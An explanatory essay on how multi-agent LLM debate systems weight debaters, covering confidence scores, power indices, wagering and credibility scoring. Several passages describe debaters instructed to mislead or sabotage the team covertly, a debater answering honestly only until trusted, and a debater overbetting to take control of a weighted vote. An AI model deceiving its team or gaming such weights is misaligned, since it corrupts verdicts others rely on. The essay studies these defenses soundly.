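A verdict can follow one debater for good reasons. It is over-dependent on debater A if it follows A when A's answer is less likely to be correct than the alternative, given all the debaters' answers, their true accuracies and any tendency to make the same mistakes. If the verdict is a probability, it is over-dependent on A when A's answer moves it further than the same information justifies.

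In the example, B and C both disagree with A on 17% of questions, and A is right in 42% of those cases (7.2 of the 17 percentage points). Letting A win these disagreements makes the verdict depend too much on A. If A's true accuracy were 90%, A would be right in 62% of such disagreements, and letting it win would be justified. The weights and verdicts could be identical in both cases, so nobody can detect over-dependence from the weights alone.

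The most direct check is to take questions with known answers, find those where the verdict followed A against the others, and count how often A was right. This can require a large test set. In this example, 200 questions would include only about 34 such cases, too few to reliably tell 42% from 50%.

A debater's reliability score should have less effect on a judge that is more accurate on its own. A judge that would be right 60% of the time alone may benefit from following a debater who is right 80% of the time, but a judge that would be right 95% of the time would not. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that no rule for consulting a source can be optimal if it depends only on the source and not on the receiver's own competence.

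### Measuring dependence on one debater

Several measures show how much the verdict depends on one debater, though the weights can't show whether that dependence is justified. The table shows the example twice, first with A's accuracy estimated correctly and then with it misjudged as 85%. The weights here add up to 1.

| Measure | A estimated at 80% | A estimated at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.45 | 0.51 |
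| Effective number of sources | 2.83 | 2.65 |
| Removing A flips the verdict when B and C disagree with it | No | Yes |
| Banzhaf power of A, B and C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shapley power of A, B and C | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 |

The largest weight is a clear sign of dependence on one debater only if it exceeds 0.5, because that debater then can't lose a weighted vote. Below 0.5, it reveals little about who decides the verdict. In the correct version, A has a weight of 0.45, but B and C outvote it whenever they agree.

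The effective number of sources is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It barely changes when A takes complete control, so a reader could take 2.65 to mean that nearly three debaters still matter. The measure suits averages better than votes, because a vote has a threshold and the effective number doesn't show when a weight crosses it. Liu and colleagues use it for numerical estimates, where the variance of a weighted average of equally noisy, independent sources is the variance of one source divided by this number.

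Removing a debater tests its influence on a particular verdict. If the weights are correct and only A answers yes, removing A doesn't change the verdict, but removing B leaves A's weight of 0.45 against C's 0.275, and the verdict becomes yes. But this test can understate a debater's control. When A is misjudged and decides every verdict, removing it flips the verdict on only 17% of questions. On another 41%, B and C agree with A, so the verdict stays the same, and on the remaining 42%, B and C disagree with each other and tie. Switching A's answer instead would flip the verdict every time.

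*Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) explains that removing one voter from the full group tests that voter in only one of the many possible groups. Power indices take the other groups into account too. In a weighted vote, a debater's Banzhaf power is the share of possible combinations of the others' answers in which its own answer decides the verdict. With the correct weights, A decides the verdict only when B and C disagree, which happens in two of their four possible combinations of answers, so A's power is 0.5. The Shapley version is the share of all possible orders of joining in which a debater turns a losing side into a winning one when it joins.

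A debater's power can differ greatly from its weight. Suppose debaters A and B are each right 90% of the time and C is right 52% of the time. The best weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Any two debaters can outvote the third, so C has as much power as A or B despite having only 2% of the weight.

However, the Banzhaf index treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. If the debaters' errors are independent, C decides the verdict on only 18% of questions, when A and B disagree, while A decides it on 48%, when B and C disagree. A designer with records of real debates should count how often each debater was decisive in them instead of relying on the index alone.

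Sarpe and colleagues' version measures how much a voter improves or worsens accuracy across all possible groups, whereas the two indices in the table don't depend on whether the verdict is right. Their formula assumes equal votes and random tie-breaking. If B and C are right and A is wrong, it gives B and C 0.5 each and A −0.25. Some systems turn contribution values like these into reliability scores.

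### When a judge model reads the scores

These calculations don't show how a score in the prompt affects a judge model. Researchers can test this by changing only the score and keeping the question, arguments and summary the same. Each version needs many runs because a model's answers can vary, and it helps to include a version without scores. If the judge's average answer differs between versions, the score caused the difference.

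The log-odds weights show roughly how large the shift should be. In Chen and colleagues' case about the lost trunk, all three debaters favoured the plaintiff, and the third had a score of 0.45. If the scores were accurate probabilities and the debaters independent, raising that score to 0.80 should raise the log-odds of a win for the plaintiff by 1.59. No shift would mean that the judge ignores the score, and a much larger shift would mean that it relies on the score too much.

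*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) uses a test in which the opposing argument stays the same and only the description of its source changes, from anonymous to expert. The test measures sensitivity to the label. A shift in response to the label isn't by itself a mistake, because the label can be a good reason to change one's mind if the experts' record shows that they are more reliable on such questions.

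In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared the size of the shift with the correctly calculated value. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and varied the stated accuracy of the hint's source. Raising that accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the log-odds of the suggested answer by 5.89. The actual increase was 1.46 for a Qwen model and 0.40 for a Gemma model. Both models also moved towards the suggested answer when told the source was never right, which should have moved them away from it.

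A judge that behaved this way would give reliable debaters too little weight and unreliable ones too much, so its verdicts might be closer to an equal vote than you would expect from the scores. But the models tested had only about two billion parameters and saw a hint without an argument, so a large judge model reading a debate could behave quite differently.

The effect also varies between questions. In the same experiments, Guo and colleagues attributed hints to a professor, a friend or a dog. When a model followed the dog's hint on a question, it mostly followed the friend's hint on that question too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 across three models. Testing a judge on only a few questions could therefore give a misleading estimate of how much it relies on a source.

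Batra and colleagues had models answer a question and then read an opposing argument from a source described as having either a strong or a poor track record. The strong record raised the log-odds of the source's answer over the model's own by 0.56 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.91 for Gemma-4-E4B. This multiplied the odds by about 1.8 for Qwen and 6.7 for Gemma. The same description of reliability can therefore affect models very differently, so replacing the judge model may change the debaters' influence even if their scores stay the same.

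### Reliability rankings among debaters

Batra and colleagues cite *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that explicit reliability rankings can redirect influence. The paper supports a narrower claim. It ranks models by sycophancy, meaning how readily they agree with a user who is wrong, and shows the rankings to the other debaters instead of a judge.

In each test, a user endorsed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and six models said whether the user was correct. Over several further rounds, each model saw the others' latest answers, given only as "correct" or "incorrect", and could change its own. In the main condition, the models also saw a label for each of the others, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on how that model had behaved alone on earlier questions. The labels raised the accuracy of the final majority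 by 10.5 percentage points, and by 14 points in a repeat on 15 new subjects.

To measure influence, Kasprova and colleagues looked at each change of answer and credited the models that had held the new answer in the previous round. Averaging their published shares over the five models that each one could influence gives these figures, where 20% would be an equal share:

| Source of influence | Without labels | With labels |
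|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 25.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama 8B | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 17.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 18.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 17.6% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 19.6% | 20.0% |

Influence moved from the Llama models to the Qwen models, but only by a few points. The smallest Llama model still had the largest share, and the largest Qwen model gained almost nothing. Kasprova and colleagues conclude that the labels help larger, more accurate models influence smaller ones, but these averages hardly support that. The measure is also indirect. With only two possible answers, a model that changes its answer matches every other model that already gave that answer, whether or not any of them persuaded it.

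Some of the accuracy gain may come from the wording of the prompt. The prompt with the labels warned against agreeing with "the user's incorrect stance", and the user was wrong in every test, so a model could score 100% by always contradicting the user. Kasprova and colleagues also tested random labels, which generally reduced sycophancy too, but less than the real labels did, so the information in the labels probably helped. A test in which the user is sometimes right would show whether the models had learned whom to trust or had just become more inclined to disagree.

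## Confidence and persuasive style mistaken for reliability

Unlike Kasprova and colleagues, many designers have no record of how each model behaved on earlier questions, so they base its reliability score on its argument or its stated confidence. Both are easy to collect, but a debater can sound more confident or argue more smoothly without becoming more accurate.

### Four things a score can measure

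A "reliability" score may measure whether a debater's answer is right, whether the evidence and reasoning support it, or how sure or persuasive the debater is. These measures agree on most questions, but they differ when a debater argues badly for the right answer or fluently for a wrong one.

In the contract example, suppose the right answer is no, because of an exception on a later page. B answers no, but hedges and cites a confidentiality clause that has nothing to do with transfers. A answers yes, quotes a real clause, explains it in confident legal prose and misses the exception. A perfect measure of each quality would give these scores:

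| What the score measures | B: right answer, bad argument | A: wrong answer, fluent argument |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | High | Low |
| Whether the argument supports it | Low | Low |
| How sure the debater is | Low | High |
| How persuasive the debater is | Low | High |

B does better only on the first measure. The second is also hard to apply, because A scores low only if the assistant finds the exception. An assistant that misses it will probably rate A's argument well above B's.

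A designer can test whether the assistant is scoring style by using questions with known answers. For each question, someone drafts a well-written and a badly written argument for the right answer, and the same for a wrong one, and the assistant scores all four. If the scores rise with the quality of the writing and hardly change with whether the answer is right, they are measuring style.

Judges can make the same mistake. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that echo a polished or confident answer despite serious errors in it. With two debaters, Qwen3-32B as the judge and hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 37% to 46% of the debates that began with one debater right and the other wrong ended with the wrong answer. The judge did only a little better than a coin toss, which would have been wrong in half of these debates.

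A polished style may not be the cause, though. The debaters disagreed on these questions, so the questions were probably harder than average. A debater may also have dropped the right answer before the judge decided. When Yao and colleagues instructed the judge to be more or less agreeable, the system's performance hardly changed.

The LLMBar benchmark tests more directly whether appearances sway a judge, by pairing a correct response with one written to look appealing. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 judge models on it. Judges whose verdicts were less consistent when two answers swapped places tended to do worse on LLMBar, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Swapping answers is an easy first check on a judge because it needs no answer key.

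### Stated confidence as a weight

The simplest way to weight debaters by confidence is to ask each one to state its confidence as a number. *ReConcile* (2023), a system in which different models discuss a question and then vote, does this. Models nearly always state high confidence, which makes it hard to tell strong answers from weak ones, so *ReConcile* adjusts each number by a stepwise rule before using it as a voting weight. On the StrategyQA benchmark, this weighted vote did better than both a majority vote and the most confident debater's answer.

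Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, use a rule of the same kind and print its steps:

| Stated confidence | Confidence used |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 0.8 |
| 0.6 to just under 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 to just under 0.6 | Unchanged |
| Under 0.3 | 0.3 |

A cap like this can stop one debater from outvoting the others. Suppose a system used the log-odds weights from the previous section, and A claimed 99% confidence in one answer while B and C each claimed 85% in another. A's weight of 4.60 would exceed their combined 3.47. After the adjustment, all three would count as 0.8, and B and C's answer would win.

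However, the cap also removes any real information in the difference between 85% and 99%. If every debater always claims at least 80%, the result is an equal vote. The steps also raise a reported confidence of 5% to 30%. They don't calibrate the numbers, because nobody fitted them to how often the debaters were right. The gain from the steps was small. Without them, the average score of Sun and colleagues' full system fell from 69.41 to 68.62, and five other sets of thresholds gave results in between.

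*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) estimates each debater's uncertainty from the model instead of relying on the confidence it states. Such estimates often use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. High probabilities for all the chosen tokens indicate confidence in the wording, which isn't quite the same as confidence in the answer. A correct answer that can be phrased in many ways may get lower token probabilities than a popular misconception with one standard phrasing. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities of the option letters.

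### Do token probabilities track accuracy?

In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) tested weights based on how concentrated each model's probabilities were. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions without debating, and the system averaged their probabilities.

| Questions | Equal weights | Weights from token probabilities | Best single model |
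|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 76.45% | 74.42% | 79.77% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 85.15% | 86.58% | 87.18% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.39% | 89.22% | 90.43% |

The weights helped on MMLU and ARC-Challenge and hurt on the medical questions. Gemma-2-9B probably accounts for much of the difference. It was the best model on the first two sets, so giving it more weight made sense there. On the medical questions it was right only 62.9% of the time, and its confidence was off by about 25 percentage points on average. Following the most confident model works when that model is also the most accurate, and the designer would have to know in advance that it is.

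In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues used BayesX, a forecasting test they built in which background knowledge often points strongly to one outcome and new evidence makes the outcomes look more evenly matched. They ran four copies of Gemma-2-9B and showed the new evidence to only one. That copy made much better forecasts than the others but was less certain. Weighting by token probability gave the best forecaster the lowest weight on every question, whether there were four, eight or twelve copies. With four copies, the combined probability forecast was off by an average of 44 percentage points, compared with 33 under equal weights.

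The same thing could easily happen in a debate. A debater that finds a complication in a contract has a good reason to become less sure, and a confidence score would then reduce its influence just when it has something useful to add. On medical research questions, where reading the relevant abstract generally helps a model settle on an answer, the weights raised accuracy from 71.7% to 79.2% when one of four copies was given the abstract.

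Token probabilities may reveal more about the quality of an argument than about its conclusion, but this depends on the debater's role. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one debater argued for how an essay should be graded and another criticised that argument. A separate model marked their reasoning and flagged critical failures. Low token probabilities identified the flagged arguments with a score of 0.804 for the first debater and 0.634 for the critic, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An assistant that relied on this signal would miss more of the critic's failures. These scores also depend on another model's judgement of the reasoning, which style may have influenced.

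### CortexDebate's remedy for overconfident debaters

Sun and colleagues argue that overconfident debaters come to dominate when influence depends on self-rated confidence. When they ran *ReConcile*, the share of questions on which all debaters agreed rose from 74% after one round to 99% after five, while the average score peaked at 67.30 in round three and then fell to 63.65. They blame the decline on a few dominant debaters, but their evidence is indirect because they didn't measure who influenced whom. Their own system also reached 96% agreement while its score was still rising, so agreement alone can't explain *ReConcile*'s decline.

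CortexDebate controls which debaters read each other. For each pair, it calculates how useful debater i's answer should be to debater j:

edge weight from i to j = C × R × I / S

| Factor | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| C | Credibility of i | 1 / (406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / M^0.28 + 1.69), with N parameters and M training tokens |
| R | Reliability of i | Average of i's own confidence over earlier rounds, starting from an adjusted value |
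| I | Difference between i and j | 1 minus the average similarity of their texts |
| S | Lack of participation by i | (d − 1) × (n − 1) − P, in round d with n debaters, where P is how often i has debated with others so far |

Debater j then reads only the debaters whose edges to j have at least the average weight of all edges pointing to j. After the last round, the system takes a plain majority vote, which doesn't use the edge weights.

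The credibility factor, C, barely distinguishes one model from another. With 15 trillion training tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters gets a C of 0.511, and one with 70 billion gets 0.538. The constant 1.69 limits C to at most 0.592. The difference factor compares texts rather than answers. A lone debater with a wrong answer may well score highest on it, because its text differs most from the other debaters' texts.

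The denominator causes the most trouble. In the first round, d − 1 and P are both zero, so S is zero and the formula is undefined. Any program that uses it needs a separate rule for that round, such as letting every debater read all the others. S is also zero in later rounds for any debater that has debated with all the others in every round.

When S is above zero, the formula strongly favours the debaters that have taken part most, so a rule intended to prevent domination can produce it. For example, if a contact means that another debater has read one's answer, each of five debaters can have had at most eight contacts by the start of round three. If A has had seven and the others four each, S is 1 for A and 4 for the rest. With other factors equal, A's edge weight is then four times anyone else's. This raises the average so much that every other debater reads only A, while A reads all four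 of them because their edge weights are equal. By round four, A has had 11 contacts out of 12 and the others five each, so its advantage grows from four times to seven.

The participation figures are weak evidence of this. On the MATH problems, Qwen and Llama averaged 11.5 and 11.4 debates per question, and Gemma only 5.5. Together, Qwen and Llama accounted for 53% of the total, compared with the 40% expected under equal participation. They were the two most accurate debaters when every debater read all the others, so the extra participation may have been justified.

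Sun and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 100 questions from each of eight datasets. These are the average scores:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 60.49 |
| Sparse graph without weights | 62.72 |
| Sparse graph with self-rated confidence | 62.13 |
| Sparse graph with C and R only | 66.69 |
| Sparse graph with ratings by other debaters | 66.71 |
| Sparse graph with the full formula | 69.41 |

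Choosing which debaters to read based on their self-rated confidence did no better than using no weights. It scored 0.59 points lower, a difference too small to mean much on 800 questions. Using ratings from other debaters scored about four points higher than using no weights, which suggests that debaters can judge each other's answers better than their own.

The version with only C and R beat plain self-rated confidence by 4.56 points, which is puzzling because C is nearly constant for models of similar size and R is an average of self-rated confidence. One possible explanation is that the cap gives most debaters the same confidence, 0.8. Tiny differences in C would then determine which debaters are above average, and the formula would become a fixed ranking of models by size and training data. Averaging confidence over rounds could also have helped. Testing a version with C alone would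 distinguish between these explanations.

In a larger comparison, the full system beat *ReConcile* by 5.6 to 11.3 points on four datasets. But the comparison used a plain majority vote for *ReConcile*, so it didn't test the confidence-weighted vote. Sun and colleagues also report using 1,000 questions from each dataset, but they describe one of the datasets, GPQA, as having only 448.

### Speaking first and the pull of other debaters' messages

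A debater can also gain influence just by speaking first. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker model debate a stronger one, speaking in turn for four rounds before a majority vote. Across ten model pairings and about 800 multiple-choice questions, they changed only whether the stronger model spoke first or last. They measured influence by how often the stronger model's answer won when the two models had disagreed before the debate, excluding debates that ended in a third answer.

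| | Stronger model speaks first | Stronger model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer prevails | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Accuracy of the verdict | 68.78% | 66.43% |

The stronger model should win most disagreements, since it was right 62% of the time alone, compared with 41% for the weaker model. But its knowledge was the same in both orders, so the 21-point difference between the two orders comes from the order itself.

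A debater's manner also affected the results. When Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to be less agreeable and had it speak last, its influence rose by 9.55 points and accuracy by 1.64. Telling it to be more agreeable cut its influence by 11.07 points and accuracy by 5.13. Being less agreeable helped in the first case because the less agreeable debater was usually the better one. When they made the weaker models less agreeable instead, accuracy fell by 2.42 points.

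Giving the stronger model more influence didn't always improve accuracy. Making it less agreeable and the weaker models more agreeable raised its influence further, from 68.4% to 71.4%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%, so the weaker models were evidently contributing something useful.

Speaking first isn't an advantage in every system. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which debaters wrote their views independently, and those placed later in the prompt had more influence. In a debate with turns, the first speaker also affects what the others write. Having debaters write at the same time removes that effect, but someone still has to choose the order a judge reads their views in.

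A message can change a debater's answer before the debater has worked through the question. Batra and colleagues looked at debaters that changed their answers after reading others' answers. They stopped each one before it had written any reasoning and made it answer at once. The debater already gave the answer it would later argue for in 65.4% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% for Gemma-4-E4B. When debaters reconsidered alone and changed their minds, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. Much of the reasoning in a transcript may therefore justify a switch that has already happened. An assistant that scores this reasoning could give a high mark to a debater that simply adopted someone else's answer.

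The apparent author of a message also matters. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another debater's text as the reader's own earlier answer, without changing a word, the log-odds of that answer rose by between 0.75 and 1.30. Moving the text to another place in the prompt changed the log-odds by at most about 0.03. Academic status had much less effect than a stated track record. Describing the source as a professor instead of a member of the public added 0.08 for Qwen, 0.01 for Llama and 0.79 for Gemma. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description.

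Debaters tend to influence each other toward the answer most of them already hold. When three debaters began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports that thirty debating copies of a model gave no more variety of answers than one on hard multiple-choice questions. The copies agreed almost completely before reading each other's answers, however, so influence explains little of that result. The results on free-form mathematics are better evidence of influence, because debate raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.78 (1 is complete agreement). Thirty debaters ended up with as much variety as 1.8 equally common answers, compared with about six when each copy revised its answer alone. But much of the extra variety among the copies working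 alone was probably different wrong answers, because they were still right and wrong on largely the same questions.

### Teams that ignore a known expert

Debaters can also give a reliable source too little influence. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four models problems such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One model in each team received the official reasoning behind the correct ranking. The team talked for four rounds and then voted. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024.

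Telling the team who the expert was made little difference. On the moon problem, the team's error was 79% larger than the expert's when nobody named the expert and 82% larger when someone did. On a similar problem about survival at sea, the figures were 56% and 59%. Naming the expert may have helped on a third task, choosing a student president, where the gap shrank from 99% to 74%.

The transcripts suggest that the models compromise instead of deferring to the expert. In one, the expert explains that a heating unit is of little use because the spacesuits already control temperature, and another model responds by proposing a compromise position in the ranking. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more did worse and teams that deferred to the expert did better. These are correlations, so teams might have compromised partly because the expert argued badly.

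The results on standard benchmarks are less bleak than the paper's summary suggests. Pappu and colleagues write that teams lose up to 41.1% even when they know who the expert is, but their results table calculates that figure for teams that didn't know. The accuracies, on 100 questions per benchmark, were:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Always following the named expert |
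|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that knew the expert did better than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but fell short of the last column by between 3.7% and 24.2% of its value. That column is an extreme standard because the researchers used the answer key to label a model with the right answer as the expert whenever there was one. The teams could not have known that the label was so good. A real assistant's scores would be wrong much more often, so following them every time would be over-dependence.

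The same tendency to compromise may have protected teams from bad advice. When one model was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the group, performance on the two survival problems fell only slightly. Making debaters defer more readily to experts may therefore also make them easier to mislead.

The debaters' final votes counted equally, so the expert could affect the result only by voting and by persuading others. If a designer has good evidence of which debater is the expert, a weighted vote can use that evidence without relying on the other debaters to defer.

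### Making debaters pay for overstatement

Wagering mechanisms make overconfidence costly. Each debater reports a probability and stakes an amount on it, and its weight is its share of all the stakes. In Luo and colleagues' version, a debater's payout once the answer is known is:

payout = w × (s − b − c × w)

Here w is the wager, s is the score of the debater's own forecast, b is the score of the other debaters' forecasts, and c is a constant that sets the penalty for large wagers. If the debater expects to beat the others by an amount A, its expected payout is A × w − c × w², which is highest at w = A / (2c). A debater that doesn't expect to beat the others should wager nothing, so if all the debaters are 95% sure of the same answer, none of them has a reason to bet.

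Suppose A correctly believes "yes" is 80% likely, while B and C both say 60%. Let the score be 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability a debater gave to the correct answer, and let c be 0.1. A's expected score is 0.84, and the others' is 0.80, so A's best wager is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2.

| What A does | Expected payout |
|---|---|
| Reports 80% and wagers 0.2 | +0.004 |
| Reports 80% and wagers 0.6 | −0.012 |
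| Reports 99% and wagers 0.2 | −0.003 |

Exaggerating either the forecast or the wager loses money on average. Sincere overconfidence is harder to deal with. If A believed "yes" was 99% likely, it would expect a much larger advantage and wager 0.76. With B and C wagering 0.2 each, A's weight would be about 66% instead of a third. A would lose about 0.055 per question on average, but the verdicts would follow its forecasts until it learned from those losses to bet less.

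Luo and colleagues used such losses, on questions with known answers, to train a small network that chooses each model's wagers from its internal state. The models themselves were left unchanged. On the medical questions, the wagers raised accuracy to 81.17%, compared with 76.45% for equal weights and 79.77% for the best single model. On MMLU they reached 86.78%, slightly below the best single model. Also correcting the models' overconfidence raised these figures to 82.53% and 87.68%. In the BayesX test, the wagers gave the best forecaster the most weight on every question, whereas token probabilities had given it the least.

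These models made separate predictions and never argued. A debater with an assigned side would need to submit a private forecast as well as its argument. Losing a wager matters only if the payouts affect how someone trains, pays or selects the debater. Simply telling a model in its prompt that it has lost points may do very little.

The guarantee also assumes that a debater tries only to maximize its payout. A debater trying to secure a particular verdict could accept a loss to gain influence. In the example, A would lose 0.016 per question on average by raising its wager from 0.2 to 0.6, but its weight would rise from 33% to 60%, enough to win any weighted vote. With a smaller c, A would lose more for the same influence, because all the honest wagers would be larger. But a smaller c would also raise the limit on the operator's losses, since this mechanism can pay out more than it takes in.

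## Scores based on a debater's past answers

Wagers penalise overconfidence only once someone knows the right answer. Another way to use that knowledge is to record how often each debater has been right and carry the record over to the next question. *Roundtable Policy* (2025) bases reliability on graded past answers in this way, instead of on stated confidence. A debater can't improve its record just by sounding sure, as long as the grader isn't swayed by style.

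The drawback of scoring debaters on past answers is that the score is fixed before the debate starts. A debater that answered 80 of 100 earlier contract questions correctly gets the same score whether it now quotes the deciding clause or misreads it. An assistant that scores the current argument might catch the misreading, but it might also be misled by good prose. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both past answers and the current argument, so a suspicious answer can lower a debater's weight despite a strong record. This matters if a debater answers honestly only until it is trusted.

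### A debater outside its best subject

A debater's record is also misleading if the new question is unlike the old ones. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives the accuracy of two small models on two kinds of question. The last column shows the record each model would have after answering equal numbers of both kinds.

| Model | Multiple choice | Arithmetic | Single record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 76.5% | 57.5% | 67.0% |
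| OLMo 2 1B | 38.3% | 74.2% | 56.3% |

The single record ranks Qwen above OLMo on every question, including arithmetic, where OLMo is much better. If the two models' errors are independent, OLMo is the correct one on 68% of the arithmetic questions that exactly one of them gets right. The ranking also depends on the mix of past questions. Qwen leads if more than about 30% of them were multiple choice, and otherwise OLMo leads.

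A debater may be more reliable in some subjects than in others, so it makes sense to keep a separate record for each subject. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses a fifth of each subject's questions, for which the answers are known, to set the weights for the rest. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) supports this approach, since which adviser was most reliable in its tests depended strongly on the task.

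But separate records for each subject are shorter. With 100 graded questions, the estimate for a debater who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If those questions are spread evenly over ten subjects, the standard error in each is almost 13 points. In the earlier example, an error of 5 points was enough to give A control of the verdict. *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (2026) calculates new weights for every question from its content and the experts' answers. This method has to learn from other questions which features of a question matter.

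### Credit for the team's answer

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, record how much credit each debater deserves for the team's verdicts, instead of counting its own right answers. They designed the method for teams in which some debaters, or even most of them, try to mislead the others. It has a judge and an assistant, which they call the coordinator and the judge. Each question goes through these steps:

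1. The debaters answer, exchange messages with some of the others and revise their answers.
2. The judge reads the final answers and each debater's credibility score, and gives the verdict.
3. The assistant compares the verdict with a reference solution and gives the team a reward between −1 and 1.
4. The assistant reads the transcript and estimates how much each debater contributed to the verdict. The contributions add up to 1.
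5. The system updates every debater's score:

new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

The paper gives 0.5 as an example of a starting score. In their conference slides, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead start each debater at 1 divided by the number of debaters, or 0.2 in a team of five. They report a learning rate of 0.1 in the experiments. At that rate, a debater with a score of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.4 would rise to 0.52 after a right verdict and fall to 0.48 after a wrong one.

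If the debaters don't talk to each other and a formula picks the verdict, Shapley values can replace the assistant's estimates of contribution. A debater's Shapley value is the average change in the team's reward when its answer is added, over all possible orders of adding the answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a tie or no answer. If the verdict is decided by majority vote, and A and B are right but C is wrong, then A and B get 0.83 each and C gets −0.67. C therefore loses credibility even though the team was right. The assistant's estimates are never negative, so they can't lower a debater's credibility when the team is right.

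If A and B were wrong and C right, all three Shapley values would change sign, and so would the reward. Multiplying each value by the reward would then raise the scores of A and B, who misled the team. Dividing the values by their total first, so that they add up to 1, avoids this. Shapley values are also impractical when debaters talk to each other, because every smaller group of debaters would need its own debate.

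### How credit can turn into control

A debater with a high score has more influence on the verdict, so the assistant has reason to give it more of the credit for that verdict. This credit raises the debater's score further.

Suppose A gets half the credit every time and the team is always right. A's score grows by 5% per question and, if it starts at 0.5, passes 1 after 15 questions. If four other debaters share the rest of the credit equally, each of their scores grows by only 1.25% per question. After 39 questions, A has more than half of the total and could win any weighted vote alone. This can happen even if all five debaters gave the right answer every time, so A need not be the most accurate.

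If the team is usually wrong, the effect reverses. The debaters that contribute most lose the most score, and those that contribute least end up with higher scores than the rest, whether or not their own answers were right.

Ebrahimi and colleagues define credibility as a number between 0 and 1, but their formula has no upper limit. Two examples in their appendix suggest that the system rescales the scores. The printed numbers fit a learning rate of 0.1 followed by dividing all the scores by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1, which prevents any score from exceeding 1. Debater A would still take control just as quickly, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their ratios. Rescaling also makes a score's meaning depend on the number of debaters. Five equally trusted debaters would each score 0.447, while two would each score 0.707.

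In one of the examples, the right answer was B and the team's verdict was C:

| Debater | First answer | Last answer | Contribution | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | A | 0 | 0.484 | 0.494 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | 0.361 | 0.369 |
| 3 | B | X | 0.4 | 0.403 | 0.395 |
| 4 | B | C | 0.4 | 0.456 | 0.447 |
| 5 | C | C | 0.2 | 0.514 | 0.514 |

The X apparently means no valid answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues present this as a success, because the assistant didn't penalise the team's two honest debaters. But debater 5 gave the team's wrong answer throughout and kept the highest score. Its contribution was about average, so rescaling cancelled its penalty. Debater 3 lost credibility, although it gave the right answer four times before dropping it.

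These scores also barely distinguish the debaters. Used as weights, they give an effective number of sources of 4.92, compared with 5 for an equal vote.

### Tests with two honest debaters and three misleading ones

The main tests used teams of five debaters built from one small model. Two were told to answer accurately, and three were told to mislead the team without revealing it. GPT-4o mini was the assistant. The table shows accuracy when the debaters exchanged messages over randomly chosen links. The brackets give the gain in percentage points over the same judge without credibility scores.

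| Questions | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.5% (+8) | 12% (+6) | 75.5% (+10.5) |
| MMLU (mathematics and statistics) | 35.5% (+15) | 21% (+9) | 43% (+25.5) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 40% (+7) | 11.5% (+5.5) | 65% (no figure) |
| Open-ended research questions | 52% (+51) | 86% (+14) | 59% (+17) |

Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the debaters arranged in a chain. Across both arrangements, the scores helped in 22 of 24 cases and hurt in one, and the remaining case has no figure. Better-placed trust probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Llama's jump from 1% to 52% on the research questions, for instance, is so large that the judge without scores may have been failing for some other reason.

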